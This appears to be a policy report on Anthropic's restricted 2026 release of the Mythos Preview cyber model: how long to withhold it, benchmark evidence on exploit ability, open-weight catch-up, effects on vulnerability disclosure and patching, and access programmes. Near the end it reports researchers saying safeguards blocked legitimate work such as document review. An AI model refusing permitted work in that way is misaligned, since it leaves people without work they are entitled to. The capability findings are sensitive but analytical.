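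The calculation changes if the developer can split the model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The public then gets most of the benefit immediately, and B covers only the functions still withheld. If B falls to 5, the developer should withhold those functions for six months. The rule therefore supports releasing general capabilities early and dangerous functions later, which is roughly what developers did in 2026. It does not support withholding the dangerous functions forever, because once q reaches 1, even a tiny benefit justifies release.

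The rule treats a hospital's loss and a software company's gain as interchangeable, and it leaves out the power a developer gains by choosing who gets access. It also assumes that the developer knows L, but the developer of a first-of-its-kind model can only guess. A developer about to publish weights, which it can't take back, should probably wait somewhat longer than the rule suggests.

### Was the danger exaggerated?

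Some critics of Anthropic think L was never large. The security expert Bruce Schneier called the whole thing a marketing stunt, according to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment* reports that the AI researcher Yann LeCun dismissed the reaction as "drama" and argued that smaller or cheaper models could achieve similar results. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quotes a critic who suspected hype because Anthropic announced a powerful model and wouldn't let outsiders evaluate it.

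Publicity is a plausible motive for restricting a model. Even Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary*, conceded that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to build buzz. But a company can also profit from a true claim, so the motive doesn't settle whether the model is too dangerous to release. It matters more whether models already on sale could do the same things as the restricted one.

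For exploit development, independent tests show that they could not. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, used a benchmark called ExploitBench. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built it from 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, and must build the most powerful exploit it can. Each flaw has 16 possible achievements, from reproducing a crash to running any code the attacker likes. The score is the percentage of achievements reached across all the flaws.

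CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports scores of 57.2 for Mythos Preview, 40.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and 38.1 for Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released seven weeks after announcing Mythos Preview. CAISI ran all three with their external filters switched off, so the scores reflect ability rather than the strictness of the filters. The set-up resembles a real danger, since attackers study new patches to find out how to attack people who haven't installed them.

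Other tests also found a jump in capability. Mosk reports that on an academic benchmark of 898 real flaws, Mythos Preview built working exploits for 157 and GPT-5.5 for 120. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had early access to Mythos Preview, and its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* calls the model "a step up" in a field that was already improving quickly. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of a 32-step attack on a company network, and did so in three of ten attempts. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into an index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend. The 90% confidence interval runs from 3 to 13 months, so we can be much more confident that there was a jump than about how large it was.

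The best evidence for the critics came from GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released about two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Digital Today reported that GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time on AISI's hardest set of tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 also led on CAISI's own set of hacking puzzles, though by little more than the margin of error.

Epoch AI gives two explanations for such results. Some testers had an early version of Mythos Preview, which really was close to GPT-5.5, rather than the stronger version Anthropic gave its partners in April. Several older benchmarks were also too easy for both models to show much of a difference. Newer, harder tests such as ExploitBench do show one.

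Some sceptics also pointed out that the launch of GPT-5.5 caused no catastrophe. This is weak evidence about the risk of releasing a model without safeguards, because the public version of GPT-5.5 had them.

The critics have a stronger case about finding flaws. Epoch AI found a huge rise in the number of serious flaws that 21 organisations disclosed, but Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in free usage. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget. The security startup AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. When Mythos Preview examined curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding flaws than earlier tools.

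Mythos Preview seems to have made the search easier. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) quotes one person who said it finds more than earlier models, with a weaker prompt. Cisco's head of security valued its speed and how it helped experts reduce false alarms. These practical gains would also lower the skill an attacker needs.

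Outsiders couldn't test the model at launch, as the critic quoted by Marcus said, but they could check some of the results. Anthropic said the model had found a 27-year-old bug in the operating system OpenBSD. Willison located the patch, dated 25 March, and confirmed that the surrounding code was 27 years old.

A capable model doesn't necessarily cause great harm, so the benchmarks don't give a value for L. In autumn 2026, Nathan Lambert argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked in April as an open-weight model. He thought GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had since reached the same level. More than a month after GLM-5.3's release, he saw little public evidence of change.

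After a wave of critical software flaws that people called "Black October", Lambert (2026) largely stood by his earlier argument in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, but doubted that "fine" was the right word. He now expected the industry to be forced into an expensive change in how it works with software.

He also explained that the damage might stay limited because finding an exploit is only one stage of an attack. Epoch AI had used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from anyone who opened it in Firefox, but a real attacker would still have to put such a page online and get people to visit it.

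On this evidence, Anthropic was right about exploits but may have overstated its lead in finding flaws. L was probably well above zero in April, though below the "actual disaster" that the podcaster Rob Wiblin predicted if criminals or hostile states got the model. That justifies a short delay, but a long one would be justified only if L were much larger or rivals were very slow to catch up.

### How quickly do others catch up?

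The ExploitBench scores don't give a value for q, because they don't measure how easily attackers can get a model's help. GPT-5.5 reached 71% of Mythos Preview's score, but this doesn't mean that 71% of the harm would have happened anyway. Attackers who use GPT-5.5 have to get past OpenAI's filters, and OpenAI can close their accounts. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, scored only 21.4, but it is an open-weight model, so nobody can cut attackers off from it, and in CAISI's tests it never refused to work on an exploit. GLM-5.2 may therefore contribute more to q than GPT-5.5, even though it is weaker.

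For this reason, the most useful figures concern open-weight models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares new open models with older closed models that perform about as well, and measures the gap between their release dates. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, from June 2026, matched closed models released in February, a gap of about four months. In the simulated network attack, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, a gap of about seven months. AISI thinks the second comparison is weaker evidence because AISI has fewer simulations than short tasks. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller.

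AISI calls this gap a "preparation time" for defenders. Epoch AI has published two more estimates, one for general ability and a newer one for cyber skills (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The table compares them with Anthropic's forecast.

| Source | What it covers | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Cyber skills of open-weight models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
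| AISI | Cyber skills of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Cyber skills of GLM-5.3, August 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability of the best open-weight models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Anthropic | Time until many other companies have Mythos-class models | 6 to 12 months from June 2026 |

If open-weight models trail by four to seven months, one of them should have matched Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. Anthropic's forecast would put this between December 2026 and June 2027. The later dates may be more realistic, because a model seven months ahead of the trend should take longer than usual to match. AISI also warns that its result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the recent jumps of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

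Barry's estimate also conflicts with Lambert's view that GLM-5.3 had matched Mythos. Six to seven months before August is January or February, when the best closed models were clearly weaker than Mythos Preview. Barry's figure seems more reliable because it is based on an index of cyber benchmarks, while Lambert says he is not a cyber expert.

Rivals also catch up faster on some kinds of attack than on others. In July, AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, which planned to publish the weights within days. According to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. Mythos Preview, the first model to complete it, had then been restricted for less than four months. But on ExploitBench, Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run arbitrary code, the most serious outcome,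 while the best closed models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

So by late July, q had probably risen a lot for attacks on small, badly defended networks and much less for attacks on a well-protected browser. A single release date for all cyber functions would be too late for some or too early for others.

### Does catching up make a restriction pointless?

A temporary restriction can be useful even if others will have the same capability within months. Their progress limits how long the restriction is useful, but would defeat its purpose only if the aim were to keep the capability from attackers permanently. A delay helps most at the beginning, when no rival has an equal model and defenders have made the fewest repairs. In the Kestrel example, the developer prevents 241 units of loss over four months, 168 of them in the first two.

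Z.ai publishes its models' weights, but it held back those of GLM-5.3 for two weeks after announcing the model on 14 August. It used the delay to test and strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Selected security partners could use the model in the meantime. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai then released the weights, and contrasts this temporary measure with the permanent registration that OpenAI and Anthropic require for their most capable cyber models.

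Two weeks is much shorter than the 90 days that vendors often get to fix a single flaw. In that time, Z.ai's partners could warn others and fix the worst problems, but do little more. Z.ai kept to a release date, but by the rule's standard it probably released the model too early, unless attackers already had something as good.

The figures support restricting Mythos Preview's cyber functions for several months, and by early December 2026 the restriction had lasted eight. AISI's estimate suggests that the protective reason for it had already expired or was about to, whereas under Anthropic's forecast that reason could last until June 2027 at the latest. Anthropic may also have commercial reasons to keep checking its customers, but these don't depend on what attackers can get elsewhere.

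Closed models have meanwhile moved far ahead. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) describes a simulated network with stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. With their cyber safeguards off, both models broke into it in every completed run, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, never did. OpenAI therefore has a new reason to delay full access to these models, with a new L and a q close to zero. That doesn't justify a longer delay for Mythos Preview, because the rule applies to each level of capability separately. A developer following it would open older cyber models while restricting the newest ones.

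## Did early access for defenders make software safer?

The companies that got Mythos Preview early disclosed many more flaws in their own software and, as far as anyone can measure, fixed them as fast as before. Nobody has yet shown that attacks became rarer. In open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, most of the flaws that Anthropic reported were still unfixed in November 2026.

The best evidence comes from Mosk, at Queen Mary University of London, who studied what happened to the companies in Project Glasswing during the first six months.

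### How the study works

A software flaw that becomes public normally gets a number in an international register, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). Its record lists the affected products, the publication date and often who found the flaw. Mosk collected all 176,384 CVEs published between January 2024 and October 2026, added 720 flaws that appear only in a Chinese national database, and assigned each flaw to the firms whose products it affects.

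The firms with access are the 12 launch partners, among them Microsoft, Google, Apple and Anthropic itself, plus IBM, which joined in May. Mosk compares them mainly with 267 Chinese firms, such as Huawei, Lenovo and the router maker Tenda. These firms could not have had the model, because Anthropic has barred companies under Chinese control from all its models since September 2025. Anthropic also bars Russian firms, but the nine in the sample contribute only 10 flaws, so adding them barely changes the results.

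A second comparison uses 26 large firms from outside China, including Oracle, Adobe and Intel. They resemble the partners more closely, but Anthropic did not name the firms that joined in the June expansion, and some of these 26 may be among them. Mosk therefore ends this comparison in May. The cutoff matters because Oracle, for example, published about 67 flaws a month in April and May, but more than 700 a month from June to September.

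The method is called difference-in-differences. It uses comparison firms because other things also changed in the months around the launch, including the AI models available to everyone. Suppose a partner published 30 flaws a month before April and 90 afterwards, while a comparison firm went from 10 to 15. The comparison firm's count rose by half without Mythos Preview. If the partner's count would also have risen by half without the model, it would have reached 45, so access accounts for the increase from 45 to 90.

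The calculation assumes that both groups would have grown at the same rate without the model. Nobody can observe that, but one can check whether they grew at similar rates earlier.

### What changed at the partner firms

The partners' disclosures rose by about 120% relative to those of the Chinese firms. The average partner had published 29 flaws a month, so the increase is about 36 more per firm each month. Disclosures of high-impact flaws, which could do more damage than the median flaw, rose by about 150%. Disclosures of flaws that an attacker can exploit over a network without an account roughly doubled.

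The partners were therefore not inflating their totals with trivial bugs. AI models are well suited to finding memory errors because a crash confirms them, but discoveries of flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as missing permission checks, rose about as much.

Mosk tested whether the partners were publishing a backlog of old reports by measuring the time between reserving a CVE number and publishing the flaw. The median fell from 75 days to 22, and the number of flaws that had waited more than 90 days did not change relative to Chinese firms. This is evidence against a backlog, although a company may reserve the number only when its fix is ready, in which case the measure would miss any earlier wait.

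The size of the effect depends on how one measures it. The table converts Mosk's main estimates into percentages.

| Comparison | Estimated rise in disclosures |
|---|---|
| All 267 Chinese firms, October 2025 to September 2026 | 120% |
| The same, with a method that gives the largest vendors more weight | 210% |
| Only the 27 Chinese technology firms that Mosk identified by name | 90% |
| Allowing for a separate upward trend at the partners | 100% |
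| Separating the effect of Claude Opus 4.6 | 60% for Mythos Preview |
| 26 large non-Chinese firms, to May 2026 | 40% |
| Pretending the launch took place in April 2025 | None |

Much of the gap between the 40% and the headline figure is probably due to timing. The comparison with Chinese firms also shows a smaller effect in the first two months, before a steeper rise over the summer. Some of the 26 comparison firms probably had the model already, which would make its effect look too small. Mosk counts Cloudflare among the firms without access, but Anthropic described Cloudflare's results with Mythos Preview in May.

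A better reason to doubt the 120% is that it includes the benefit of Opus 4.6 as well as Mythos Preview. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 to the public in February, but Chinese firms couldn't use either model. With Opus 4.6 separated out, access to Mythos Preview raised disclosures by about 60%. Even this split is rough, because the partners were already using Mythos Preview in March and the calculation credits part of that early work to Opus 4.6.

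Mosk's figures on who found the flaws raise another doubt. The partners' own teams found about 32 flaws per firm each month after the launch, up from 4, which is the most direct sign that the model helped. But reports of flaws in the partners' products from individual outside researchers, who had no access to the model, also rose, from 11 to about 33 a month. Most of these reports came from newcomers, because researchers who had specialised in the partners' code moved to other firms' software. Something other than Mythos Preview, perhaps public AI tools, evidently caused part of the rise. The comparison with Chinese products corrects for this only if it affected those products equally, and independent researchers' finds in them rose by only about a quarter.

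Another concern is that Anthropic chose large American firms whose software many others depend on, and these firms might have sped up their search for flaws even without early access. The pretend launch in 2025 showed no effect, which is reassuring. Mosk also found no statistically significant difference in trends in the months before access, though the monthly estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest earlier rise.

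China's disclosure rules also differ. Vendors must report flaws to a ministry within two days, and researchers may not publish details before a fix exists. A constant difference would not bias the comparison, but a crackdown in April 2026 would have made the partners look better than they were. Mosk found no sign of one. After the launch, Chinese vendors issued CVE numbers for 62 of their flaws a month, up from 46. However, outsiders could not tell if the authorities withheld flaws that never reached any public database.

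Epoch AI's *Disclosure of serious cyber vulnerabilities spiked around the release of Claude Mythos* (2026) supports the basic finding without a comparison group. By its count, notable organisations published around 1,500 flaws of high or critical severity in June, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before the launch. This confirms a large rise but doesn't isolate the effect of Mythos Preview, because OpenAI was running a similar effort called Daybreak.

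Access to the model almost certainly increased the number of flaws the partners found and published. "More than doubled" is a reasonable estimate of the effect of access to Anthropic's models in general, but it is probably too high for Mythos Preview alone.

### Did attackers exploit fewer flaws?

Publishing more flaws could have backfired, since attackers also learn from patches. To check whether it did, Mosk used two catalogues of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, one from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and one from the security company VulnCheck.

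Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the partners' flaws within a month of publication. After the launch, that share fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to Chinese firms. But the number of the partners' flaws that attackers exploited did not change relative to the large non-Chinese firms. The partners together published about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months, both before and after the launch.

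The two results are compatible because the share can fall when the firms publish more flaws, even if attackers exploit just as many. Mosk calls this dilution. For example, if attackers exploit 14 flaws, the share is 1.4% when the firms publish 1,000 and about 0.6% when they publish 2,200.

The number of exploited flaws deserves more weight than the share, because a hospital breached through one flaw is no safer when that flaw is part of a longer list. The fall in the share is also statistically fragile, since it rests on 13 partners and very few exploited flaws in Chinese products. Compared with Chinese firms, the fall is significant over one month but not over three. Compared with the large non-Chinese firms, it is significant over three months but not over one. Mosk describes the decline as "suggestive rather than established".

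An unchanged number of exploited flaws is still fairly good news, because public code for exploiting the partners' flaws increased by about two thirds, roughly in line with disclosures, and attackers don't seem to have made more use of it. But the evidence is thin, since the post-launch count covers only flaws published in April and May. It can rule out a doubling of exploited flaws but not a moderate change in either direction.

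The number of zero-days did not change either. In Mosk's data, these are flaws that attackers were already exploiting when the flaws became public. There should have been fewer of them if the head start had worked as its supporters hoped. This is only weak evidence against the head start so far, because attackers had probably developed most of these exploits before April. The partners together also have only about four zero-days a month, so even a large fall would be hard to see within half a year.

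Patrick Garrity is more sceptical about the danger itself. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he traces 442 CVEs to Anthropic and finds that attackers have exploited only two, which he takes as evidence against Anthropic's warnings. But we would also expect few attacks if Anthropic had found the flaws first and maintainers had repaired them. In Mosk's data, attackers exploit about 1% of all published flaws within two or three months, so two out of 442 is not unusually low anyway.

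Mosk assumes that attackers did not have Mythos Preview. Fortune (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report of the only known exception, a small group that gained unauthorised access in April but did not use it for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating the report.

### The patching bottleneck

In May Anthropic announced that its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity within a month. Outsiders couldn't check most of the company's total because the usual 90 days for preparing a fix had not yet passed.

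Far fewer flaws have become public. Mosk's main estimate implies about 470 additional disclosures a month across the 13 firms, or roughly 2,800 in half a year. Cloudflare reported finding 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, yet Mosk's data include no CVEs from Cloudflare in April or May. A company that runs software on its own servers can often repair it without telling anyone, so some flaws will never appear in a public register, and counts of disclosures probably understate what the partners achieved.

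Anthropic publishes more detail about a separate effort to scan open-source programs itself. By 22 May it had reported 530 serious flaws in these programs to their maintainers, who had patched 75 (14%). For flaws of all severities, the May figures come from Anthropic's announcement and from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a message to a security mailing list. The November figures come from the dashboard itself (Anthropic, 2026).

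| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws with a patch | 6% | 12% |

The share with a patch doubled, but the number of reports without one also grew, from about 1,500 to almost 4,500. VulnCheck counted only 217 fixes, based on entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. The ledger leaves out most details of a flaw until the disclosure period ends, so the count probably misses some recent fixes.

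Some of the unpatched reports do not describe real flaws. Anthropic sent 3,225 of them to maintainers without the usual check by an outside security firm. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, writes that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports. Of the 34 he had analysed by early November, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were of low severity.

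Anthropic's own accuracy figure is much higher. The outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that this rate includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers will not fix. The rate therefore measures how often the model describes real behaviour in the code, and is weaker evidence of whether maintainers benefit from the reports.

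Somebody must reproduce each flaw, judge how serious it is and report it to the maintainer, who must then design and release a fix. By November the outside firms had reviewed only 17% of the candidates, and Anthropic calls this human review the "rate limiting step". Several maintainers told Anthropic in the spring that they were overloaded, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly. Maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw.

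Anthropic has tried to get flaws fixed faster. It says many partners now use Mythos Preview to write patches as well as to find flaws. In August the company put $35 million of credits into a fund for open-source security, a move TNW (2026) linked to slow patching. In October it launched a scanner that maintainers can run on request, sorting the results themselves. This lets Anthropic send out findings faster but, as Garrity objects, it shifts the work of checking them onto the volunteers the programme was supposed to help.

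Mosk's results on repair look much better. The Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes researchers' discoveries to vendors, records when it reported each flaw and when the vendor fixed it. In these records, the partners did not become slower at fixing flaws relative to other vendors, and the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Linux distributors also passed on fixes for the partners' flaws as quickly as before, with a median of one day.

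These measures cover only flaws that somebody has fixed or disclosed, so they would miss a growing number of secret, unrepaired flaws. But there is also a real difference between the two settings, because Microsoft pays engineers to repair its code, while volunteers make repairs in their spare time. Anthropic makes the same point about its business customers, who used a public model, Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

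Neither Mosk nor Anthropic observes whether users install the patches, so all these figures measure repairs to software as its makers ship it rather than the safety of the computers people use.

### Access is not the same as restriction

Mosk compares firms that had the model with firms that did not. The comparison shows how access affected the partners, but not what Anthropic achieved by keeping everyone else out. If Anthropic had sold Mythos Preview to anyone from 7 April, Microsoft and Google would still have had it and would probably have found much the same flaws.

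Suppose the partners find 100 serious flaws whether or not others have the model. A general release might let other firms find 60 more in their own products, but it might also help attackers exploit 20 that they would otherwise have missed. Mosk's study provides evidence about the 100, but the choice between restriction and release depends on the 60 and the 20, and researchers can't estimate either number from what happened without a general release.

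The attackers' behaviour without Mythos Preview is a poor guide to what they would have done with it, so the 20 can't be reliably inferred from that behaviour. They had many more published flaws to choose from but did not exploit more of them, which suggests that they lack the time or skill to use everything available. If so, a few more flaws would hardly matter to them, but a model that writes working exploits would ease that shortage of time and skill.

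A better test may come when attackers can freely use models as capable as the restricted ones. If they then exploit more flaws in the products of firms that never had early access than in the partners' products, that would suggest early access protected the partners. Mosk's data can be extended to check this, though the partners differ from the excluded firms in other ways that could also explain the result.

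The repair figures bear on how long a restriction should last because, under the stopping rule for Kestrel, a delay is worth more while defenders are making progress. Between May and November, open-source maintainers patched about 100 flaws a month from Anthropic's reports. At that pace, they would need almost four years to fix the flaws still open in November, assuming Anthropic sent no more reports and none of the open ones were mistaken. Rivals are likely to catch up within months, so no restriction could last long enough for maintainers to clear the backlog. Paying people to check and repair code would do more to make these programs safer than extending the delay.

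## Who decides who gets access, and who is left out?

Developers decide who gets access, and they publish more about whom they admit than about why they refuse people. In April 2026, Anthropic itself picked the users of Mythos Preview. By December, most security workers could apply to Anthropic or OpenAI for a model with fewer safeguards, but the two companies still wrote the rules, judged the applications and handled the complaints.

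### How Anthropic chose the Glasswing partners

Anthropic chose its partners mainly by how many other people depend on their software. The twelve launch partners are all headquartered in the United States. Mosk describes them as among the largest producers of the operating systems, browsers, cloud services and security software that other firms rely on. Anthropic did not name the about 40 other organisations it admitted in April.

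In June, Anthropic explained in slightly more detail why it had chosen about 150 more organisations. It said that a successful attack on the code of any of them could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people, but did not explain how it reached that figure. Anthropic declined to name the new participants, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026), but RTTNews' *Anthropic Boosts Project Glasswing to 150 Organizations in 15 Countries* lists Samsung, NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, among them.

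If a company can give only a few partners access, it makes sense to choose them by how many people their software affects. If Google repairs its browser, everyone who installs the update is safer, including people whose employers have never heard of Glasswing. But a regional hospital may also run an appointment system that only a dozen clinics use, and an AI developer that uses this criterion will never offer access to the company that makes that system.

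Anthropic has a decent reason to keep the names secret, since a public list would show attackers whose accounts are worth stealing. But it could have published the method behind the estimate without exposing anyone.

### From invitation to application

Both companies now run programmes that anyone eligible can apply to. When Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program started in the spring, customers whose legitimate security work had triggered the filters could ask for an adjustment through a form, *Cyber Use Case*. Since October the programme has also covered the Mythos models, in the three tiers for defence, authorised attacks and attacks on critical systems.

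Anthropic normally stores approved users' traffic to look for misuse. It forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass data destruction in every tier, and it can narrow or withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies.

OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, is now called Daybreak. In August OpenAI divided it into two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as analysing malicious software, and Daybreak Red is for authorised attacks and advanced research on flaws. OpenAI says it considers an applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". The last criterion probably favours applicants who already have a reputation. Buying more from OpenAI doesn't guarantee access.

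### One researcher's application

Petra, a hypothetical researcher, works alone and lives on bug bounties, the fees companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws in their products. She looks for flaws in home routers and wants a model that can help her confirm them and, in difficult cases, write an exploit as proof.

She tries Anthropic first, in early December 2026. As an individual, she can apply only for Defense Access. She needs a paid plan, a government photo ID and perhaps a live selfie, and she must describe her security work. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* explains that Persona, an identity-checking company, holds the images. Anthropic publishes these basic requirements, but not how much experience she needs or what would make her description good enough.

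Anthropic aims to answer within two days, down from the seven business days it gave in October, but Petra can only wait if Anthropic misses that target.

Suppose Anthropic turns her down. In October, Anthropic published five considerations that could count against an organisation:

- Its main business might fall outside defence.
- Anthropic might be unable to confirm who it is.
- It might operate under laws that could force it to hand over its access.
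- It might work mainly for military, intelligence or police customers.
- It might have applied for a tier with stricter requirements than it could meet.

The 2 December version of the rules leaves this list out. Anthropic doesn't promise in either version to explain individual decisions to applicants. Petra can apply again after seven days, and Anthropic recommends doing so with stronger evidence, but she would have to guess which part was weak. The company's page on identity checks mentions appeals, so she may be able to contest a failed ID check, but the programme's rules don't describe an appeal against the decision itself.

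If Anthropic accepts her, she can use the model for her own bounty research but not for a client. She also gets a clearer way to complain. Fintable (2026) published an email in which Anthropic's safeguards team tells an approved customer how to report a wrongly blocked request and promises to review the specific block.

Petra still can't use the model to develop exploits, because that requires Red Team Access, which is open only to organisations. She could register a company, and Anthropic accepts a recent credit for a publicly registered flaw as evidence if it is in the company's name. Without that or similar proof, a small firm must be at least a year old and employ at least two testers with professional certificates, so Petra could not qualify this way on her own. She would also have to attest to security controls, including background checks. Anthropic aims to decide within two weeks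 but says high demand is causing delays.

OpenAI asks for more at the start. Petra must have a paid plan, turn on stricter account security and register a physical security key before she can begin the identity check. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region. It publishes the factors it considers but no target time for decisions on individuals.

If she fails the check, OpenAI's support staff cannot overrule the decision or tell her what went wrong, under rules the company published in November. A forum post, *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, describes one user's experience of this. The user had been in the programme since April and had to move to a new account to meet the new security rules. The identity check seemed to succeed, but the user then got a message that either OpenAI couldn't verify their identity or the account was ineligible. It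 didn't specify which, and advised the user to contact support.

OpenAI has also admitted a fault in its verification process. After correcting it, the company removed some individuals from Daybreak Blue, apologised, and invited them to reapply without guaranteeing that they would regain access.

An impostor who learns why a forged passport failed can make a better one, so the companies are justified in not explaining refusals based on identity checks. That doesn't justify withholding the reason when Petra's work falls outside the programme, since she could use that answer only to describe her work better or to stop applying.

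### What it cost independent researchers

Outside researchers like Petra had no access to Mythos Preview, while the partner companies whose code they searched did. Mosk studied 7,237 outside researchers, each credited with at least one flaw published in 2024. Mosk calculated the share of each researcher's 2024 finds that were in the partners' code, and tested whether researchers with a high share changed their output after April 2026.

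Researchers who had worked only on the partners' code reported about 57% fewer flaws in it than they would have if they had followed the same trend as unexposed researchers (coefficient −0.832; e^−0.832 ≈ 0.43). By the same comparison, they reported about two and a half times as many flaws in code from other firms outside China (coefficient 0.891). Their chance of reporting anything in a given month did not change, so they moved to other code rather than giving up.

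The numbers behind these percentages are small. For the 981 researchers who had found more than half of their 2024 flaws in the partners' code, the fall amounts to about one flaw per researcher every two years. Part of the fall may have started before the launch, because these researchers were already finding gradually fewer flaws in the partners' code during 2025.

Mosk measured credits, not income. If the big companies pay better bounties than the firms these researchers moved to, the researchers may have earned less while reporting more flaws. Mosk thinks returns to this work probably fell, but has not measured them.

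Exclusion also doesn't explain the whole effect. After a general release, Petra would have had the same tool as the partners, but she would have had to compete with them and with every other researcher who bought the model. The move also benefited the public, because firms without Mythos Preview got more attention from experienced researchers.

### Small firms and firms abroad

Smaller companies lost both a way to protect themselves and a chance to sell products. In *Cut Off*, a May 2026 essay on AI policy, Leicht describes security start-ups and allied governments reading the list of Glasswing partners and finding only American corporations. A start-up that wants to build a flaw scanner on Mythos needs its own access and Anthropic's approval for the product. The verification programme did not accept applications for products in October, but by December it accepted them for defensive products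 whose users can't instruct the model or see its raw output.

Anthropic had offered such a product itself since August, when it added Mythos 5 to Claude Security. For at least six weeks, it sold a scanner while start-ups could not apply through the programme to sell similar ones. The whole reason may be that Anthropic can monitor its own product more easily than another company's, but it now approves or rejects products that compete with its own.

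Chinese and Russian firms could not buy access to Mythos Preview. Mosk warns that this makes software security unequal between countries. It also affects people outside the excluded countries, such as someone in Brazil with a Lenovo laptop, who depends on software whose maker could not use the model. Firms elsewhere had a better chance of getting access after June, when Anthropic admitted organisations from more than 15 countries. Anthropic can still reject them for reasons they don't control, since it considers whether a government could compel a company to share its access.

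Leicht thinks access would be scarce even without security concerns. Running an advanced model takes a lot of computing power, so each customer a developer serves leaves less for the others. He expected the newest capabilities to keep getting more expensive and American firms to get them first. Instead, prices for Mythos have fallen by more than half since April. This makes a chip shortage a less convincing explanation for the remaining restrictions, though it doesn't prove that there are enough chips.

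### The developer's own staff

A developer's employees can use a new model before any customer. Anthropic's staff were working with Mythos Preview before the company announced it. An essay from late June 2026, *Model access for third-parties*, uses the term "model access gap" for the difference between such employees and outsiders who work on AI safety, such as auditors and independent researchers. It gives five causes, starting with the one it considers most serious:

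1. The developer never releases its best model.
2. The developer releases it months after its staff start using it.
3. The public version has safeguards that don't apply to staff.
4. Outsiders can't afford as much use, or run into usage limits.
5. Outsiders can't train the model further for their own purposes.

A gap in access matters because outsiders check developers' claims about their models and invent some of the methods for keeping those models safe. They need models both to study and to use as tools in their own work.

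The essay argues that the same delay in access will do more damage later on. Staff use the best model while outsiders use an older one, so staff's lead equals the speedup from the best model divided by the speedup from the older one. This lead grows if models improve at an accelerating pace. In one forecast the essay cites, the best internal model in June 2028 speeds up software research 2.8 times and a model three months older perhaps 2 times, so staff are 1.4 times as fast as outsiders. In February 2029 the figures are 84 and 9, so staff are about nine times as fast. These numbers are speculative, and the essay says they probably exaggerate the gap for outsiders, because most of their work isn't software research.

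Developers have continued to release their best models, and several stronger than Mythos-level models have gone on sale since the essay was published. The greatest concern in the essay was that these releases would stop, and it gave perhaps a 10% chance that Mythos-level models would be the last generation on general sale.

Safeguards caused more problems for outside safety researchers than the essay predicted. It said none seemed to be complaining about refusals, but several complained in the replies. One wrote that cyber safeguards had been "a huge issue" for research on keeping AI systems under control. Another, who worked on long-term strategy, found that Fable often blocked requests that involved little more than reviewing documents. Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous behaviour, had no version of Fable without the filters on AI research.

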